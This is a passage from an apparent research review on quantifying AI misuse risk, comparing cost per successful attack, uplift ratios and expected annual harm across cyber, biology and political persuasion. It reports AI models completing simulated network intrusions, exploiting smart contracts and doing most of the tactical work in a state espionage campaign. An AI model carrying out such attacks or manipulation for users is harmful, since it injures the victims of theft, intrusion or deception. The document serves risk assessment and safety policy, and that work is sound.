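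Search matters less when the target is fixed and the model nearly always succeeds, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on AISI's hardest cyber range. The median run there cost $168. In such cases, cost per attempt and cost per success are almost the same, and neither includes the cost of dealing with human defenders.

There is little data on what people charge for the same work. *BountyBench* (2025) compares the cost of running models with the bounties that companies pay people who report or fix flaws. However, it gives no separate value to exploits, and what a company pays for a report may be very different from what a criminal pays for an attack.

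Smart contracts allow a rough comparison of human and model costs. Huang and colleagues had a model estimate how long each exploit would take a person to write, and 47% fell between half an hour and two hours. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, writing one of these would cost $50 to $200. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $2.39 per contract across the whole set, and on these mid-length exploits it extracted about half the funds that the original attackers had taken. Even allowing for its failures, GPT-5.5 is probably at least ten times cheaper for writing exploits, which is only one stage of the work.

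### Why biology has no figure

No one has measured what a biological attack would cost with or without AI. Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Researchers can't run the attacks, and too few have succeeded in the past to give a reliable average.

The estimated cost of a success would depend mostly on the probability that an attempt succeeds, so experts who agreed on every item in the budget could still disagree a thousandfold about the result. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt cost $1 million. A success would cost $10 million on average if one attempt in ten succeeded, and $10 billion if one in 10,000 did.

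Dividing the cost of an attempt by its probability of success may not be valid, because it assumes that the attempt can be repeated. A cyber attacker can run a model a thousand times in parallel and ignore the failures, but a failed biological project can use up months of work, injure the people involved or lead to their arrest, so few groups could make a hundred attempts. Skill is also hard to express as a price. A group may be able to buy equipment but not the judgement to work out why an experiment failed.

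Harmless laboratory trials can help estimate how much labour a given harm would take. In Active Site's study, each novice had up to 156 hours of laboratory time. Dividing each group's total hours by the number of people who completed the core tasks gives about 3,000 hours per success with AI models and 2,400 without them. So few people succeeded that this difference means little, and the figures exclude the laboratory and materials, which the organisers supplied. But hours per success does at least include the time spent by people who failed.

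Karnofsky points to a precedent, the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked recent physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. Such an exercise can measure how much expert time a design takes but not the cost of building it, and in biology the physical work may be the larger part of the cost.

### What prices capture

Measuring cost can reveal changes in scale that a test of skill can miss. If a model is no more persuasive than a human canvasser but costs a hundredth as much to run, an experiment that compares single conversations will show no gain. The model could still let a small group reach as many people as a national campaign, provided those people were willing to talk to it.

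The cost of a successful exploit has also been falling. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for one fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models, in about six months. If token prices had stayed the same, an attacker could have bought 3.4 times as many successful exploits for the same money. The test score for any one exploit would not have changed, because each model succeeded at it.

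A 70% cut in model fees lowers the cost of finding a flawed smart contract by about 70%, because fees were the only cost in the experiment. The same cut takes only 70 cents off the $74 cost of persuading a voter recruited through Meta. A general fall in AI prices therefore makes some attacks much cheaper and barely changes the cost of others, which is a strong reason to report model fees separately from other costs.

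### Where prices mislead

Some actors cannot achieve a given harm at any price. A hostile government may have billions of dollars but no newspaper that voters trust, and a terrorist group may find no specialist willing to help. If a model supplies the missing part, the cost falls from infinite to finite, a change that cannot be expressed as a percentage. Measures of spending also leave out the risk of prison, which may deter a criminal far more than the expense does.

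Averages also hide thresholds below which spending achieves nothing. Suppose a campaign needs 20,000 extra votes to win and pays $74 for each. Winning costs $1.48 million, and a campaign that spends half of that still loses. Similarly, a biological project that completes nine steps out of ten may cause no deaths. In these cases a cost per vote or per step is misleading, and the evaluator should give the cost of the whole outcome.

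The minimum budget needed to cause harm matters when comparing domains. Theft from smart contracts has hardly any minimum, because each success brings in money by itself, so cyber may attract many small attackers who can each do some damage. A harm in biology or politics that is expensive and can't be achieved in part may be within reach of only a few well-funded groups.

The measure also doesn't include what defenders have to spend. Huang and colleagues asked the same models to repair flawed contracts. Repairing a contract with GPT-5.5 cost $2.31 in fees, almost the same as attacking one, but only 23.4% of its repairs both stopped the original attack and left normal transactions working. Only 94 of the 541 contracts in the full collection met the conditions for testing a repair, partly because many contracts can't be changed once they are on the blockchain.

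Finding a flaw often costs defenders less than checking and fixing it. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, over 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Professionals had to check the severe ones by hand, and the software's maintainers then had to write and distribute repairs. An attack that costs $1,000 might cost $100 or $1 million to prevent, a difference that matters a great deal but does not show up in the attacker's costs.

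Defenders' reactions can also make the estimate out of date. Karnofsky gives the example of AI that is very good at fraud. Early losses might lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same AI, which would raise the cost of a successful fraud. An estimate made before defenders respond is a fair guide to the first attacks but may greatly exaggerate the total damage.

### A voter, a network and a death

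The figures so far are costs per success, and "success" has meant a persuaded voter in one domain and an exploited contract or breached network in another. Turning them into costs of harm takes one more term:

cost per unit of harm = cost per attempt ÷ (success probability × harm per success)

One political conversation on Prolific cost $2.39, the same as the average cost of one attempt to steal from a smart contract in *CyberChainBench*. Determining which activity is more dangerous also requires the other two terms.

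All the figures needed to calculate this cost are available for theft from smart contracts, though this is only one narrow kind of theft. Running GPT-5 cost $1.22 per attempt. It succeeded in two of 2,849 attempts and took an average of $1,847 per success, which works out at 94 cents spent per dollar stolen.

An intruder who breaches a network may look around and leave, or may cause losses like those from NotPetya, a 2017 cyber attack for which Karnofsky cites an estimated $10 billion in damage. A price of $168 per breach is useful for tracking how cheap intrusion is becoming on one test network, but the harm per breach could vary by many orders of magnitude.

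A persuaded voter is an even less certain unit of harm. Campaigns routinely persuade voters by legal means, and many people would consider some of that persuasion beneficial. The harm depends on whether the persuader lied, who was behind the campaign and whether the votes changed the result. Chen and colleagues also measured support for policies, so their "vote" is a changed opinion that may not affect what someone does at an election.

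A death, by contrast, is plainly a harm, but comparing it with stolen money requires a judgement about what a life is worth. Deaths are the natural unit for biology, which is also the domain where both the cost per attempt and the probability of success are unknown.

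## Expected casualties and damage

Expected annual harm, in deaths or dollars, is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the probability of success and the average harm per success. Several groups have tried to estimate it this way for cyber and biology, but many of their inputs are little more than educated guesses.

### From attempts to harm

Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, succeed 10% of the time and take $50,000 from each victim. They can expect 100 successes, so expected harm is $5 million a year. AI can change all three numbers. If it raises attempts to 1,200, the success rate to 12% and the takings to $60,000, expected harm is $8.64 million. AI's contribution is the difference from the baseline:

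added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the success probability and h is the average harm per success. The subscript 1 means with AI, and 0 means without it. In the example, AI increases each factor by 20%, which increases harm by 73%, or $3.64 million, because the three factors are multiplied together.

When attackers differ greatly, analysts have to calculate expected harm separately for each type and add up the results. For example, amateurs might make 1,000 attempts, succeeding 1% of the time and causing $1,000 of damage per success, while professionals make ten attempts, succeeding half the time and causing $1 million per success. Expected harm is $5.01 million, nearly all of it from the professionals. Averaging the success rates and the damage across all 1,010 attempts before multiplying would give about $163,000, about a thirtieth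 of the correct figure.

The success probability often needs breaking down too, because an attack has several stages. If all of them must succeed, their probabilities multiply:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives the example of an attack on a large company's network. The attack has seven uncertain stages with success rates from 50% to 90%, and it succeeds only 8.4% of the time overall. Improving the stage where attackers fail most often could raise the overall rate the most. Raising the 50% stage to 100% would double the overall rate, while raising the 90% stage to 100% would increase it by only a ninth.

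Each stage's probability must be conditional on success in the earlier stages. A group that has passed three difficult stages is probably more skilled than the average group that started, so it has a better-than-average chance of passing the fourth.

Some stages can be passed in more than one way. An attacker might get into a network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If the attacker can try both, and the two chances are independent, the stage fails only when both routes fail:

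p = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

If the attacker can try both routes, with a 30% chance of success by one and 20% by the other, the stage succeeds 44% of the time. The true figure is lower if a well-defended company tends to block both. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also allows for stages where the attacker can try only one route, and the chance of success is then the chance for that route.

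### Nine cyber attack scenarios

That study, led by the AI risk-modelling organisation SaferAI, is one of the first systematic attempts to estimate the expected harm of AI-assisted cyber attacks. Its nine scenarios range from phishing emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include data theft, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of infrastructure. For each scenario, the researchers estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. They measured all damage in dollars, although cyber attacks can also cause psychological harm and deaths.

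The no-AI baseline came from crime statistics, case studies and expert review. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware against small companies. They saw hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from two benchmarks and estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve them. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their disagreements in a workshop and revised their answers.

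A single scenario required up to 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A computer then drew random values from within each expert's stated ranges, multiplied them and repeated the process many times to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

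With the best AI of late 2025, expected harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected harm from phishing rose most, because AI was already good at researching targets and writing personalized emails. Expected harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. None of the four factors explained most of the change across all scenarios.

The two falls are probably not real. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, but conceded that a top state agency could limit such problems. Part of the fall came from how the simulated experts changed the baseline ranges. These were often lopsided, with a small chance of very large losses, and the simulated experts replaced them with narrower, more even ranges. That lowers the average even if the typical loss stays the same.

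In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*). The campaign is another reason to doubt that AI mostly hinders states, though one campaign can't show that espionage as a whole became more damaging.

Human and simulated experts can be compared directly only on ransomware against small companies. Their estimates of success probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans therefore expected a much larger rise in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, the study's estimates for them are lower than human experts would have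 given.

The humans made mistakes too. One gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking it into account. The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their Bayesian network, a diagram of how the factors depend on one another, is more useful than the numbers. Someone who disagrees with one estimate can change it and see how the total changes. Jackson and colleagues recommend such networks for setting cyber thresholds, because companies' current thresholds have little connection to evidence.

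### A total for cybercrime

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, puts a single figure on the harm one model would add. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence, but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report a crime and the FBI's figures don't cover the whole world.

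The paper divides the $500 billion among ten types of attack and estimates what a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. The table combines some of the types.

| Type of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | $80 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | $40 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | $85 billion | $15 billion |
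| Ransomware against small companies | $55 billion | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Elite and state-level attacks | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The attacks in the first four rows, which need the least skill, account for $49.65 billion of the added harm. For phishing, for example, the baseline is 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success. The paper assumes that AI adds 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these succeed, which adds $19.2 billion of harm.

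This total counts only the extra attempts. If the criminals behind the original 80 million attempts also used AI and raised their success rate to 12%, phishing alone would cost another $16 billion. Applying the paper's higher success rates to existing attacks in the first five rows would add $96.5 billion, bringing the total to about $164 billion. The total therefore depends more on whose attacks are assumed to improve than on most of the individual estimates.

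The researchers describe their inputs as illustrative. They chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion, so the large share of low-skill crime is an assumption rather than a finding. The estimated damage added by AI is also proportional to the baseline. AI would add $13.6 billion if existing cybercrime cost $100 billion, and $135.8 billion if it cost $1 trillion.

Defenders also use AI, but the headline figure makes no allowance for any harm this prevents. The paper recalculates the total with defensive AI cancelling part of the added low-skill crime. The total falls to $55.5 billion if it cancels a quarter, $43.1 billion if it cancels half and $30.7 billion if it cancels three-quarters. Cancelling all of it would leave about $18.25 billion. The researchers think defensive AI is most mature against these common attacks, so the headline figure is better read as an upper estimate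 in this respect.

Who can use the model matters even more. The paper's guess is that letting anyone download it would double the added harm, to $135.8 billion, and that limiting it to vetted users would cut it to $0.32 billion. Nobody has measured how well such vetting works, so the second figure is a target for safeguards rather than a prediction.

The paper's firmest conclusion is that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion of expected harm a year, whichever baseline in the range is right. That threshold is low, only 0.2% of $500 billion, so the conclusion could easily be right even if the estimate of $67.9 billion is far off.

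### Success rates from The Last Ones

The success rate for attacks on large companies is the only number in the calculation that comes from testing a model. The paper takes it from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, so the paper assumes that 60% of the extra attempts succeed.

Even the completion rate on the test itself is uncertain. For GPT-5.5, the paper uses the two completions in ten attempts given in OpenAI's documentation, while AISI reports three in ten. With so few attempts, two completions are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, so the two figures are compatible. Each additional completion in ten raises the paper's estimate of added harm by $3 billion. An earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded in only three attempts, and using that result would have lowered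 the estimate by $9 billion.

The success rate is much harder to apply to real companies. In The Last Ones range, the attacker starts with access to the network and nobody defends it. A real intruder must first get in, which the paper estimates has a 60% chance of success. Including that stage would cut the overall success rate from 60% to 36%, even if no defender responded. The range also ends when the attacker takes control of the network, before any money is transferred.

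The paper's second estimate of the same success rate is 8.4%, from multiplying the probabilities of the seven stages. Those probabilities came from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, which differs from the attack on the range. The paper leaves the sevenfold gap between the estimates as an open question and uses the higher rate. With the lower rate, added harm from attacks on large companies would be about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

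A model's performance on the cyber range doesn't change the total very much. According to the paper, a model that never completed the range would still add $49.9 billion, and one that always completed it would add about $80 billion. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has since solved a harder AISI range in every completed run, would presumably be near the higher figure. Most of the estimated harm comes from phishing, fraud and simple malware, and a better score on a network intrusion test doesn't affect those parts of the calculation. For the total to track the danger of new models, it would also need to include results from tests of fraud and phishing.

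### Biology without a track record

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the same formula to biology, measuring harm in deaths, but gives no number. In cyber, researchers can check estimates against crime reports, known software flaws and tests on simulated networks. The record of biological attacks is too short to check any of the three factors in this way.

The researchers looked for a test that current models hadn't already maxed out, that several organisations had validated and that covered the whole path to an attack, but found none. Written exams cover only part of that path. Anthropic's trials with experts cover more, but other organisations can't repeat them.

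Some barriers are informational, while others are physical, require hands-on skill or are institutional, such as checks by suppliers. Language models help most with the informational ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50% chance of overcoming the informational barriers, 5% for those needing hands-on skill and 2% for the physical ones. The chance of overcoming all three is 0.05%. Perfect information would raise it only to 0.1%, because the other two kinds of barrier would remain.

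When there is more than one way past a barrier, the overall chance of passing it is higher than the chance by any single route. AI systems that guide laboratory work or control equipment could also weaken barriers that are now physical or depend on skill. The paper therefore treats these barriers as something to monitor, not as permanent protection.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that uplift trials are so common in this field because reliable risk estimates are lacking. A trial can at least measure one of the steps leading to harm. Two groups have nevertheless used expert judgement to estimate the risk across all the steps.

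### Forecasts of an epidemic

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, and the risk at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, as measured by the Virology Capabilities Test.

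Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but further testing showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The forecast doesn't quite support the conclusion that the risk is now 1.5%, because the experts may have assumed that an AI that did well on the test would also be very useful in a laboratory. Active Site's later trial, in which novices with AI did no better on the core tasks, suggests that the link between test performance and usefulness in a laboratory is weaker than it looked. The experts might also have given a higher baseline if they had known how capable AI already was.

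The survey also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to do a demanding piece of laboratory work. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. These safeguards need not change how the underlying model scores on a capability test, so a measure based on capability alone would miss most of the reduction.

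The survey's definition of an epidemic sets a minimum number of deaths but no average. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would mean 1,200 extra expected deaths a year if each epidemic killed 100,000 people, and 30,000 if each killed 2.5 million. Calculating expected casualties from the survey's percentages therefore also requires an estimate of the average number of deaths per epidemic.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, models expected casualties only for epidemics started deliberately by individuals or very small groups. His model has six factors, ranging from how many people have the necessary ability to how many would die. He estimated these factors from past cases, comparisons with other crimes and expert interviews.

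Righetti put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.15%, rising to about 1% if AI substantially lowered the barriers of laboratory skill and planning and nobody added safeguards. AI would then add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, raising the total from about 2,000 to 14,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters then made their own estimates, and their median rose from 2,000 deaths to 8,000.

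These central estimates are closer than would be expected given their uncertainty. Righetti's 90% interval for the higher-risk case runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, and the reviewers' runs from 550 to 250,000. The reviewers had read his analysis before giving their figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

### Persuasion has no harm unit

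Phishing and business email fraud, which work mainly by deceiving people, account for $34.2 billion of the $67.9 billion cyber estimate. Counting them as persuasion instead would halve the cyber total and give persuasion a harm figure in dollars. Harm from political persuasion is much harder to express in dollars than harm from fraud, which is easy to count because the victim loses a definite sum.

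No published model appears to estimate the expected harm of AI persuading the public. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) comes closest, with a formula that multiplies how often a risky decision arises by the chance that it goes wrong and by the resulting harm. However, the paper applies the formula only to people who oversee AI, and its eight experts disagreed about which scenarios were riskiest. It also acknowledges that the harm can be hard to quantify.

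Existing tests do not measure casualties or damage. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) records how far a model shifts opinions in a dialogue and how often it succeeds. The six models it lists succeeded between 82% and 99% of the time, but a success counts the same whether the opinion concerns a trivial matter or an election.

*DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) gives manipulative text a "harm score" that combines the intensity of the manipulation (weighted 40%), the effect on the worst-affected group (30%) and the risk over time (30%). The score can't serve as the harm term in the formula because it doesn't correspond to a number of victims or dollars. Different weights could also change which of two models scores higher. The score can still help someone decide which conversations to review first.

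*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates harmful persuasion from other persuasion by defining manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. This definition excludes honest argument, however effective. It does not establish how much harm a manipulated opinion causes, and the study raises the question of whether results from harmless experiments apply to real manipulation.

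Several steps also separate a conversation from political harm. Chen and colleagues' cost study assumes that one conversation in 20 has a lasting effect. At that rate, a million conversations would change 50,000 opinions. If one in five of those people voted differently, the campaign might gain 10,000 votes. That would change the result of an election with a margin of 5,000 votes, but not one with a margin of 50,000. Expected harm depends on the chance of a close result and on how bad the result would be, and no persuasion experiment measures either.

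Even after a close election, it is hard to say what a particular campaign contributed. If three AI campaigns each brought a candidate 15,000 votes, and the candidate needed 20,000 of those votes to win, any two campaigns would have been enough. Measured against a baseline in which only that campaign is missing, each campaign therefore contributed nothing to the outcome, although the three together decided the election.

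Economists use Shapley values to share credit in such cases, and SaferAI used them to divide the rise in cyber harm among its four factors. In this example, each campaign would get a third of the credit. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but a company can't use it to predict what would happen if it withheld its model from one campaign. The same problem arises with single messages, because a voter may see hundreds before an election.

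The European Union has paid for work that could fill some of this gap. According to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025), the European Commission put out a €9 million tender with six parts, one of which covers harmful manipulation. In the tender text on AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act* page, the Commission asks for risk models, scenarios and thresholds, so the work could lead to estimates for manipulation and biology that use the same method.

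The Commission has chosen teams for at least two of the other parts. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes a team for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that includes SaferAI. Technopolis Group is modelling "sociotechnical" risks. By early December 2026, the project did not seem to have produced an expected-harm model for manipulation.

### What a death is worth in dollars

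Governments usually convert deaths into dollars with the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, which is not the amount a person would accept in exchange for certain death.

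*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that the US Department of Transportation publishes a dollar value for a death, but measures biological harm in deaths so that its estimate doesn't depend on a disputed conversion. For a benchmark, it instead cites laws in California and New York that define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Treating the two triggers as equally serious implies $20 million per death. This is only a rough guide, because the laws don't equate the triggers and the first also includes serious injuries.

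Righetti used a much lower rate. His 12,000 extra deaths correspond to about $100 billion, or $8.3 million each.

The dollar value assigned to each death can determine whether biology or cyber appears more harmful. Righetti's reviewers estimated about 6,000 extra deaths a year from biology. At $8.3 million each, those deaths amount to about $50 billion, less than the $67.9 billion of added cyber harm. At $20 million each, they amount to $120 billion, which is more. The two domains are equal at about $11.3 million per death.

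This comparison is only an illustration. The cyber figure is for a model that existed in 2026, while the biology figure is for abilities that Righetti treated as a future possibility. The conversion also puts a value on the deaths in an epidemic but not on closed businesses, lost schooling or long illness, whereas the cyber figure includes spending on defence. A fair comparison would count the same kinds of loss in both domains.

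### When rare events make up the average

An average can depend almost entirely on very rare events. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people and a 0.1% chance of one that kills 10 million. The first adds 1,000 expected deaths a year and the second adds 10,000, although it is ten times rarer.

If the chance of the larger epidemic were 0.01% instead, total expected deaths would fall from 11,000 to 2,000. Experience would do little to show which estimate of that chance is right, because a decade without such an epidemic has a 99% chance under the higher estimate and a 99.9% chance under the lower one. Experts could therefore disagree more than fivefold about expected harm for their whole careers without either side being proved wrong.

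Righetti's figure of 14,000 deaths a year is the median of his simulations, so half of them gave a higher figure. The average is larger because some gave far higher figures. If the simulations roughly follow a lognormal curve, a common choice for quantities that vary by large factors, the average would be about three to six times the median. Comparing the median for biology with an average for cyber would therefore make biology look much safer than it should.

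Cyber has the same problem on a smaller scale. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, a few very large losses pulled the human experts' average above the middle half of their estimates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* assumes 12 attempts a year at a national-scale attack, each with a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. That implies an attack as costly as NotPetya about every ten months even without AI, which looks far too frequent. These attacks account for only $12 billion of the $500 billion baseline, so correcting their frequency would hardly change the total, but it would matter a great deal to anyone using the model to prepare for the worst cases.

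Publishing the chance that harm will exceed each of several levels avoids some of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, and it could also ask about 1 million and 10 million. Cyber researchers could estimate the yearly chance of an attack costing more than $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion. When two domains have the same expected harm, governments could then see whether it would come from steady losses or a single disaster, without having to agree on the value of a life.

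## How the four measures relate and why they rank domains differently

Four quantities connect the measures. For any kind of attack, let c be the cost of one attempt, p its chance of success, h the average harm per success, and N the number of attempts per year. As before, the subscript 0 means without AI and 1 means with AI.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Expert time at which p = 50% on test tasks | c, h and N |
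| Uplift ratio | p₁ ÷ p₀ | c, h and N |
| Cost per unit of expected harm | c ÷ (p × h) | N |
| Expected annual harm | N × p × h | c |

If AI changes only the success probability, the baseline links uplift to expected harm:

added harm = baseline harm × (uplift ratio − 1)

If AI also changes how often people attack or how much damage each success does, the ratios multiply:

H₁ ÷ H₀ = (N₁ ÷ N₀) × (p₁ ÷ p₀) × (h₁ ÷ h₀)

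Here H is expected annual harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses the term "efficacy uplift" for the ratio of success probabilities and "volume uplift" for the ratio of attempts. Uplift trials normally measure only efficacy uplift, so they miss any harm that comes from more people attacking.

Attackers' budgets link cost to expected harm. Attackers spend N × c a year in total, so:

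expected annual harm = yearly spending on attacks ÷ cost per unit of harm

A harm can therefore be very cheap to cause and still do little damage overall, if few people spend money on causing it.

The curve used to fit a time horizon gives p, the probability of success, for a real attack of any length, but only if the test tasks resemble that attack and the model carries out the whole attack. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles from four hours to eight, and b, the steepness of the curve, is 1. For an attack that would take an expert half an hour, p rises from 89% to 94%. For an 80-hour attack, it rises from 4.8% to 9.1%. When an attack is much longer than the horizon, doubling the horizon multiplies p by about 2^b, which is 2 if b is 1 but only 1.4 if b is 0.5. Two domains with identical growth in time horizon can therefore have different growth in success rates.

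### An invented example

The three domains in this table are invented, and the numbers are not estimates for biology, cyber or persuasion. Attempts in domain A are rare, expensive and hardly ever successful, but a success is a disaster. Attempts in B are common and often succeed. C has a huge number of very cheap attempts that each do little damage. The example assumes that all three domains share a unit of harm, which real domains do not.

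| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability without AI | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Success probability with AI | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Harm per success | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Attempts per year | 1 | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0.50 |
| Uplift ratio | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Added harm per year | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| Cost per unit of harm with AI | $33,333 | $3,333 | $2,500 |

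A has the highest uplift ratio, B has the most added harm, and harm is cheapest to cause in C. AI triples the success rate in A, but the baseline there is only 10 units of harm a year, compared with 200 in B. C ranks below B on added harm partly because attackers spend only $250,000 a year on C, compared with $1 million on B. If they spent $1 million on C and its success rate stayed the same, its expected harm would be 400 units a year, more than B's 300.

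Ranking domains by how cheap it is to cause harm can give a different order from ranking them by how much AI has reduced that cost. AI cuts the cost of a unit of harm in A by two-thirds, from $100,000 to $33,333. This is the largest fall of the three, so A ranks first on cost reduction. But A is still the most expensive domain in which to cause harm, and C is the cheapest.

Now suppose the average success in A causes 100,000 units of harm instead of 10,000. This could happen if one success in a hundred caused about nine million units. A's added harm rises to 200 a year, twice B's, although no test result has changed. Its cost per unit of harm falls to $3,333, the same as B's, and its uplift ratio is still 3.

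A guess about the worst case can therefore determine which domain ranks higher. A overtakes B on added harm if its harm per success exceeds 50,000 units, five times the original figure. An error that large would not be unusual. The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) reports that uncertainty of a factor of three to ten or more is not uncommon even in mature risk assessments, such as those for natural hazards.

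### Reversals in a published model

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* contains a similar reversal within cyber. It assumes a model raises the success rate of ransomware attacks on small companies from 20% to 30%, and the success rate of phishing from 10% to 12%. Ransomware has the higher uplift ratio (1.5 compared with 1.2), but phishing has more than twice the added harm ($19.2 billion compared with $8.25 billion).

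Both totals leave out any rise in existing attackers' success rates. Including it would make the added harm almost equal, with ransomware slightly ahead at $35.75 billion to $35.2 billion. The inputs are illustrative, but the order depends on whose attempts an analyst counts.

Uplift and harm can move in opposite directions. For attacks that use previously unknown software flaws against well-defended organisations, the paper assumes 2,500 attempts a year and a 20% success rate. AI adds 125 attempts by less skilled newcomers, of which 1% succeed. The average success rate falls to 19.1%, which looks like negative uplift, but expected harm rises by about $60 million a year.

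### Where the conversions need evidence

Success rates are harder to measure directly when success is rare. In the invented example, a trial would need about 300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise in B at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the rise in A would take about 7,800 per group. Researchers therefore test something easier, such as one stage of an attack, and must then estimate how much a gain at that stage improves the chance of completing the whole attack.

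*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that benchmarks are most useful for finding out whether a capability exists, not how likely or damaging its use would be. Analysts usually rely on expert judgement to estimate likelihood and damage. For its expert estimates, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* ranked one benchmark's hacking tasks by how long the fastest human team took on each.

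The estimates in effect convert human working time into success probability, but the conversion depends heavily on the benchmark. The experts' estimates rose more steeply with task difficulty on a second benchmark, and the researchers could not tell whether this was because that benchmark was more relevant or because its tasks covered a wider range of difficulty.

The hardest stages of a test can also differ from the hardest stages of a real attack. On AISI's 32-step corporate network, the main bottlenecks were moving between computers and extracting data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* takes its stage-by-stage probabilities from a ransomware model in which AI helps most with getting in and running malicious code. Varying the success rates of the two bottleneck stages moves the paper's estimate for a complete attack from about 5% to 12%. Evaluators could check test results against authorised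 attacks on real, defended networks, but no similar check is possible for a complete biological attack.

Harm over a year also depends on the number of attempts, which may change when success becomes easier. If the doubled success rate in domain C also attracted 50% more attempts, C's added harm would rise from 50 units to 100, equal to B's. In SaferAI's study, the simulated experts cited the risk of detection by police and a lack of infrastructure as limits on such growth, and attempts per attacker were not the largest source of change in any of the nine scenarios.

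Attackers also choose their targets. The National Research Council points out that an intelligent adversary looks for poorly defended places where an attack would do great damage, so the likelihood of each attack changes as defenders protect targets. It concludes that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, the homeland security counterpart of N × p × h, is not an adequate way to calculate terrorism risk.

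Analysts can try to model how the quantities affect one another, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues note that five quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form 45. Most current models treat the quantities as independent, which is rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

Converting successes into harm is difficult even without AI, because the record of biological attacks is short and political persuasion has no unit of harm. AI may also change the harm per success by letting attackers target larger or better-defended victims. If nobody has tried a particular attack before, such as amateurs sabotaging a uranium-processing plant, analysts have to estimate the number of attempts without past data.

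### One number or a profile

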